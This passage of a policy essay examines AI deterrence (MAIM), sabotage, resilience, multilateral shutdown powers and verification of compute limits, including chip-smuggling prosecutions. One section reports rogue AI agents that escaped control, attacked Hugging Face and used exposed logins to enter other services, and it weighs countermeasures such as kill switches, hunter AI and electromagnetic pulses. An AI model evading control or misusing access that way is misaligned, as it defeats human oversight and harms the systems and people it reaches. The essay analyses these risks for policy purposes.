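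Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but everyone would recognise a national blackout, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether research had become autonomous. Companies also have a commercial reason to automate a little more research every month, and no similar incentive pushes anyone towards causing a blackout.

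### Can sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

For now, AI projects are fairly exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They call security at most labs "remarkably lax" and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The critics mostly doubt that this would be enough. After an attack, a developer can go back to the last good checkpoint. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. In two war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an earlier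 criticism he made with two colleagues at RAND, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

If two governments delay each other's AI projects, the same one may still win. If an American project needs 12 more months and a Chinese one needs 15, and each government delays the other's by six, the Americans still finish three months ahead. The extra half-year would help if they used it to negotiate or make their systems safer, but neither government would have a new reason to give up the race.

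Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival that carries on has to spend money on protection, may choose less risky methods, and reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is reasonable, but much weaker than claiming that nobody would dare to try. They also don't believe a state would continue if it met such a response, but that again depends on whether the response would work.

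Better security could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* prefers deterrence to racing but warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Verified software that protects hospitals would also protect frontier AI developers, so progress in cyber defence could remove the less extreme options.

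### Can the two sides keep it from becoming a war?

A threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. If American officials expected that, they would ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage.

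The ladder of escalation is supposed to help because each small attack shows resolve and gives the other side a chance to stop. But MIRI distinguishes between denial, which makes the project fail, and punishment, which hurts the rival elsewhere. If sabotage only delays a project, a determined government will be tempted to turn to punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Punishment is usually more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

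RAND's researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, because the country bidding for total power is the aggressor. They expect international norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. At present, though, bombing a data centre to stop a model being trained would be an act of war in response to an ordinary commercial activity. A government that struck first would have to justify the attack to its allies with evidence it had probably obtained by spying and might not want to share.

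### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Critics' doubt about MAIM | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Missiles in the air | AI advances in many small steps | Autonomous research is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
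| Visible in time | Warning systems detect a launch | Rivals may hide or misread progress | Reaching superintelligence would take months or years |
| Known attacker | Each side knows who fired | An AI attack may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Ability to respond survives | Enough missiles survive a first strike | Advanced AI might disable it | MAIM acts before the rival can attack |
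| Response works | Some warheads always get through | Developers can rebuild or move | Data centres and chip supplies are very exposed |
| Weapon stays under control | A bomb can't launch itself | AI might escape | This gives others a further reason to stop the project |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes, after years of practice | Not yet | Officials will learn as the stakes become plain |

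The main difference is in the fourth row. Cold War leaders could wait because they could still hit back after an attack. MAIM requires a government to act first, which is why Mazarr says it inverts the logic of MAD.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if its prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of striking. If *D* is 100, *I* is 1 and the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12. If the chance is only 10 percent, because the enemy keeps its missiles on submarines, the prize must be worth more than 910.

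In the same model, a country that comes second in the race to human-level AI gets almost nothing and cannot hit back. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers that disaster too. Waiting is therefore unsafe, so each side has a reason to race. MAIM is meant to supply the missing deterrent by threatening to sabotage a project before anyone wins. The threat is credible only if sabotage reliably works, which critics doubt more than any other part of the proposal.

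Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, and say that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts were also preventive, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

### Resilience instead of threats

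Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would still watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its power grids, networks and data centres harder to knock out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it.

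Mazarr wants governments to hide, disperse and protect their AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Under MAIM, however, a government that does this looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance.

The case for threatening sabotage depends largely on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If so, there is never a good time to attack, and resilience is clearly the better policy. But if automated research suddenly ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and states might then break a promise not to attack.

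Resilience still looks like the better place to start, because stronger power grids and networks are useful whoever is right about MAIM. It does less to address the other risk MAIM is meant to address, that a rival loses control of its own system.

### Spreading the power to intervene

Some supporters of MAIM would spread the power to intervene across many states. In the most developed version, an international body would concentrate most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few monitored sites. It would respond to violations in steps, first by restricting access to the best models and eventually by cutting off computing power. Member states would have their own off-switches, which a minority, perhaps 30 percent, could trigger together. Any state with the means could still attack a site as a last resort, in case someone captured the international body.

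In the original proposal, the superpowers mostly watch and threaten each other. In this version, France or Britain would have a say, and no great power could protect a dangerous project by vetoing action against it.

Requiring several states to agree would also make mistaken shutdowns less likely. Suppose each of ten members has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly deciding that a project is dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. If any member can act alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 18 percent a year. If three must agree, it falls below 0.1 percent. The mistakes might not be independent, though, since allies often rely on the same intelligence. The last-resort attack needs no vote, so one frightened government could still act alone.

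The larger difficulty is getting the United States and China to join. They would have to place most of their best chips under a body that a minority of other countries could switch off, possibly for commercial reasons. The United States has recently been unwilling to accept a binding agreement even on autonomous weapons. Members would also need a way to check that no member had withheld chips.

### If nobody controls the system

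Threats between governments can't restrain an AI system that has escaped every government's control. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. Companies are building kill switches, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

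Officials would first have to work out who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for which participants played the president's top national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Under MAIM, an error could be disastrous, because American officials might mistake an escaped AI agent for Chinese sabotage and retaliate.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He assesses three things that the United States might in theory do alone, at short notice and with global effect:

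- **Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much of the AI's hardware they would disable, because buildings and equipment have different amounts of shielding. They could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might take them for a first strike.
- **Internet shutdown.** This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and the attempt would cripple services that people depend on.
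- **Specialised AI tools.** One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it.

He rates the specialised tools as relatively more likely to work, and they would do less damage than the other two, but they remain speculative. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to beat it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Restrictions that kept the hunter safe might make it too weak. It could have more computing power than the rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal what it used.

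Vermeer suggests combining the options, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort, but warns that even this might fail. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries need to plan their response together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most.

His assessment leaves out cheaper local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they can't stop an AI that is already everywhere. But they could work well at the beginning. If a rogue AI started as one copy and the number doubled every day, there would be 16 copies after four days and about two million after three weeks. Engineers could disconnect 16 machines in an afternoon if someone had noticed the escape and the countries involved had already agreed who could order the disconnection.

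## Can rival states verify that a limit is being kept?

Threats of sabotage and agreed limits both depend on knowing what a rival is doing. Suppose the United States and China each promise to stop training larger AI models. If one country secretly breaks the promise while the other keeps it, the one that cheats may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Neither side will hold back for long without verification, which means checking on the other without relying on its word. The checks must catch a serious violation early enough for the other side to respond, but they don't have to catch every violation.

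Governments have barely begun to build ways to check that rivals are keeping to a limit. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that European, American and British rules on computing power have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. The most detailed plan for stronger checks is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

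### Counting and locating chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to its data centre. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses in order to bill them. Governments would still have to create a shared register and get inspectors into the factories, including those of China's growing chip industry.

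Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult. Larger data centres are easier to find largely because they use more electricity. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Sixteen chips need about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply.

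### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres already have fences, guards and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves these sites as highly feasible and achievable in under two years. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving certain factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the design of each building for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

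Most of the equipment needed to verify a limit exists. Governments lack trained inspectors and an agreement to admit them to each other's data centres. They would also have to protect the secrets kept there, since a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would be a few metres from the weights of a frontier model.

### Devices that record what chips do

An operator could declare all its chips and still use them to train a banned model while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing.

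Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A program trained on readings from permitted work, including answering prompts and sitting idle, flagged readings that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, even when the training ran alongside permitted work. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

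An earlier approach was to show the detector examples of AI training and have it look for similar activity. According to Kimpson, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reached 97 percent accuracy this way. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent when training was disguised in one way the detector had not seen, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

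Kimpson's detector depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of that recording made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording closely.

The experiment also used a single chip and a tiny model. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run uses many chips at once, but that approach needs testing in a real data centre.

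Meters inside the chips would be more direct. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, most chips would have meters between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the IAEA's seals, because tamper-proof hardware is an unrealistic standard.

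*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both governments could trust to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. So far the device is only an outline design.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Satellites and spies would look for anything members did not declare. Governments already use both, but neither prepared American officials for DeepSeek's R1. The MIRI draft would forbid members to hide sites from each other's satellites, a rule taken from Cold War treaties. It would also create an office where governments could share what they find without exposing their sources.

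Employees can reveal things that satellites can't see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers could expose a project even if it trained its model across many small sites, which inspectors would struggle to find. If each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1 percent chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them.

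California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities, but it does not help a Chinese engineer who knows about a secret data centre in China. The draft would offer such people and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. The main nuclear treaty has no such protection, so governments would have almost no precedent to build on.

### What the draft agreement would require

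The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Every council decision would need both countries' consent, and either could veto the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other countries could join but would have no veto. Membership would let them buy AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

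The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations:

- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run and check that it uses only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10^23.

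People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations is still strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many, and California's strictest disclosure rules start at 10^26, a hundred times the limit.

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared data centre. Members would have 120 days to arrange this, and owners could still use their chips remotely. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

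The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training over many small sites, or produces better AI chips. Members would have to prevent anyone from publishing or teaching the banned parts of this research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

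If one member suspected another, it could ask for an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Punishments would start with sanctions. The last resort would be sabotage or military strikes, which other members would promise not to retaliate against. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

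The inspection rule is seriously flawed because it requires the council to agree unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, at least for the two countries that matter most.

### How long would a banned training run take?

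Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and training uses 40 percent of that. Each chip then does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The same run on sixteen chips takes 156 million seconds, or about five years.

| Chips | To reach 10^22 | To reach 10^24 | To reach 10^26 |
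|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to break the ban, because they assume that the chips run at 50 percent of capacity and use less precise arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. On either estimate, someone with a legal number of unmonitored chips would need a long time to break the ban.

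Ten thousand hidden chips would be a much bigger problem, because they could finish a training run within the five days the draft gives an accused country to explain itself. A register that members update every 90 days would also be too slow, and for large sites only continuous monitoring is fast enough.

But a model trained with more than 10^24 operations isn't necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a safety margin. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same 10,000 chips 290 days, which is long enough for a satellite to detect the heat or an employee to report the run.

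### Cheaper training weakens a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen chips that need five years for a run of 10^24 operations today could therefore train an equally capable model in about 20 months if they started next year, and in less than seven months if they started the year after. A cheater who waited two years for better methods would finish in about two and a half years, including the wait, instead of five.

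The rate is uncertain. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a factor of about 1.9 a year. Even at that rate, the 16 chips would need only nine months after three years of progress. Improvements can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of seven.

Governments could keep lowering the limits on computing power, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that, so they would also restrict research.

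### Evidence from chip smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and attempts to evade those rules show how people might cheat on a treaty. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over one alleged scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* contains only allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

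According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. When the manufacturer came to check, the defendants allegedly showed it thousands of dummy servers. They also allegedly prepared some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number labels.

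On 8 December prosecutors charged another man. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers containing Nvidia technology partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. According to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. The charges are against individuals, but Megaspeed itself is under criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that other restricted buyers also obtained Nvidia chips.

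If the allegations are true, the amounts are large enough to matter for a treaty. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 chips. Even if half the money went on other parts of the servers, the other half would buy about 8,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in less than four days.

The dummy servers also show that inspectors should switch the machines on and have them do a calculation that only real chips could finish in time, rather than just count boxes and read labels. Investigators did obtain camera footage of men preparing the dummies, which is mildly encouraging, but prosecutors say the real servers were already in China by then.

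A treaty would make some chip smuggling harder, because China would have to help look for missing chips, whereas today it has no duty to enforce American export rules. But a treaty would not stop a government that wanted to cheat, and a government could hide chips far better than a few private smugglers can.

### Nuclear inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention

The usual model for an AI treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The system failed to stop four countries from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, and inspections deserve some of the credit.

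Like nuclear work, large-scale AI training needs rare equipment from a few suppliers and buildings that use a lot of power, which is useful for verification. However, a country that steals a finished model can copy it in minutes, which it couldn't do with a stolen bomb.

AI research is hard to inspect for the same reason biology is. A small team can do dangerous biological work in a laboratory that looks like any other, and a few programmers looking for a cheaper way to train a model are just as hard to spot. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no verification system, only voluntary reports and a review conference every five years. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose secrets without catching cheats.

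The MIRI draft combines a limit on computing power, which inspectors could probably check, with a research ban, which they mostly couldn't. The limit depends on the ban, because each year of secret research weakens the limit.

### Where the United States and China stand

American policy is mainly to stay ahead, which is the purpose of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In December the Justice Department called the diverted servers "Super Intelligence Technology", and its prosecutions are meant to keep such equipment out of China. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as inspectors tracked them, so the United States would have to give up its best means of slowing China in exchange for the right to inspect.

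China has recently expressed more concern about AI in public. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026).

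The essay suggests that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly, which they would have to do before negotiating. But the essay does not bind the government, and a domestic law lets China regulate its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. In 2024 the two countries agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of intent with no inspections, and both governments could sign it without giving anything up.

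### Is an agreement feasible?

Supporters argue that physical conditions favour verification for now. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, a handful of companies make them, and governments have counted missiles and inspected each other's factories before. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and suggest starting with hotlines, lists of large data centres and advance notice of big training runs. Public opinion may help, since tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, according to the 2026 conference version of the paper.

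Ansari is less optimistic about the technology. Of the 20 hardware methods he reviews, the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. They may be ready only around the time chip manufacturing becomes too dispersed for governments to control. Meters that become common in 2032 will be much too late if AI starts improving itself in 2027.

The draft's reason for concentrating on training is also out of date. In August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research, but a year later Claude was leading about a quarter of that research at Anthropic. Inspectors would now have to know what a model is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one, and current sensors can't distinguish an agent designing a better training method from one answering a customer.

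A complete halt looks unverifiable today. Verifying a limit on very large training runs looks much more realistic, because a hidden site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need most of a year to reach 10^26 operations. That time would shrink quickly as training became cheaper, but keeping a modest limit for a few years would give both governments practice in inspecting each other.

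### Would enforcement concentrate power?

An organization that can find every large group of chips and switch it off has great power over people who depend on AI. Under the draft, two governments would decide what everyone else may train. Officials would track researchers' careers and could punish them for teaching banned methods. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and might face attack. As with licensing, officials could turn these powers against people they disliked.

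Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the system, but think the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, shared control and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

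This answer is strong only for readers who think superintelligence is likely. Anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit. The shared control also protects the United States and China from each other much better than it protects everyone else from the two of them. Because the council decides unanimously, either government could keep the restrictions in place for decades after the other wanted to lift them. An expiry date that both had to renew would prevent this, but it would also let either government end the halt by letting the restrictions expire.
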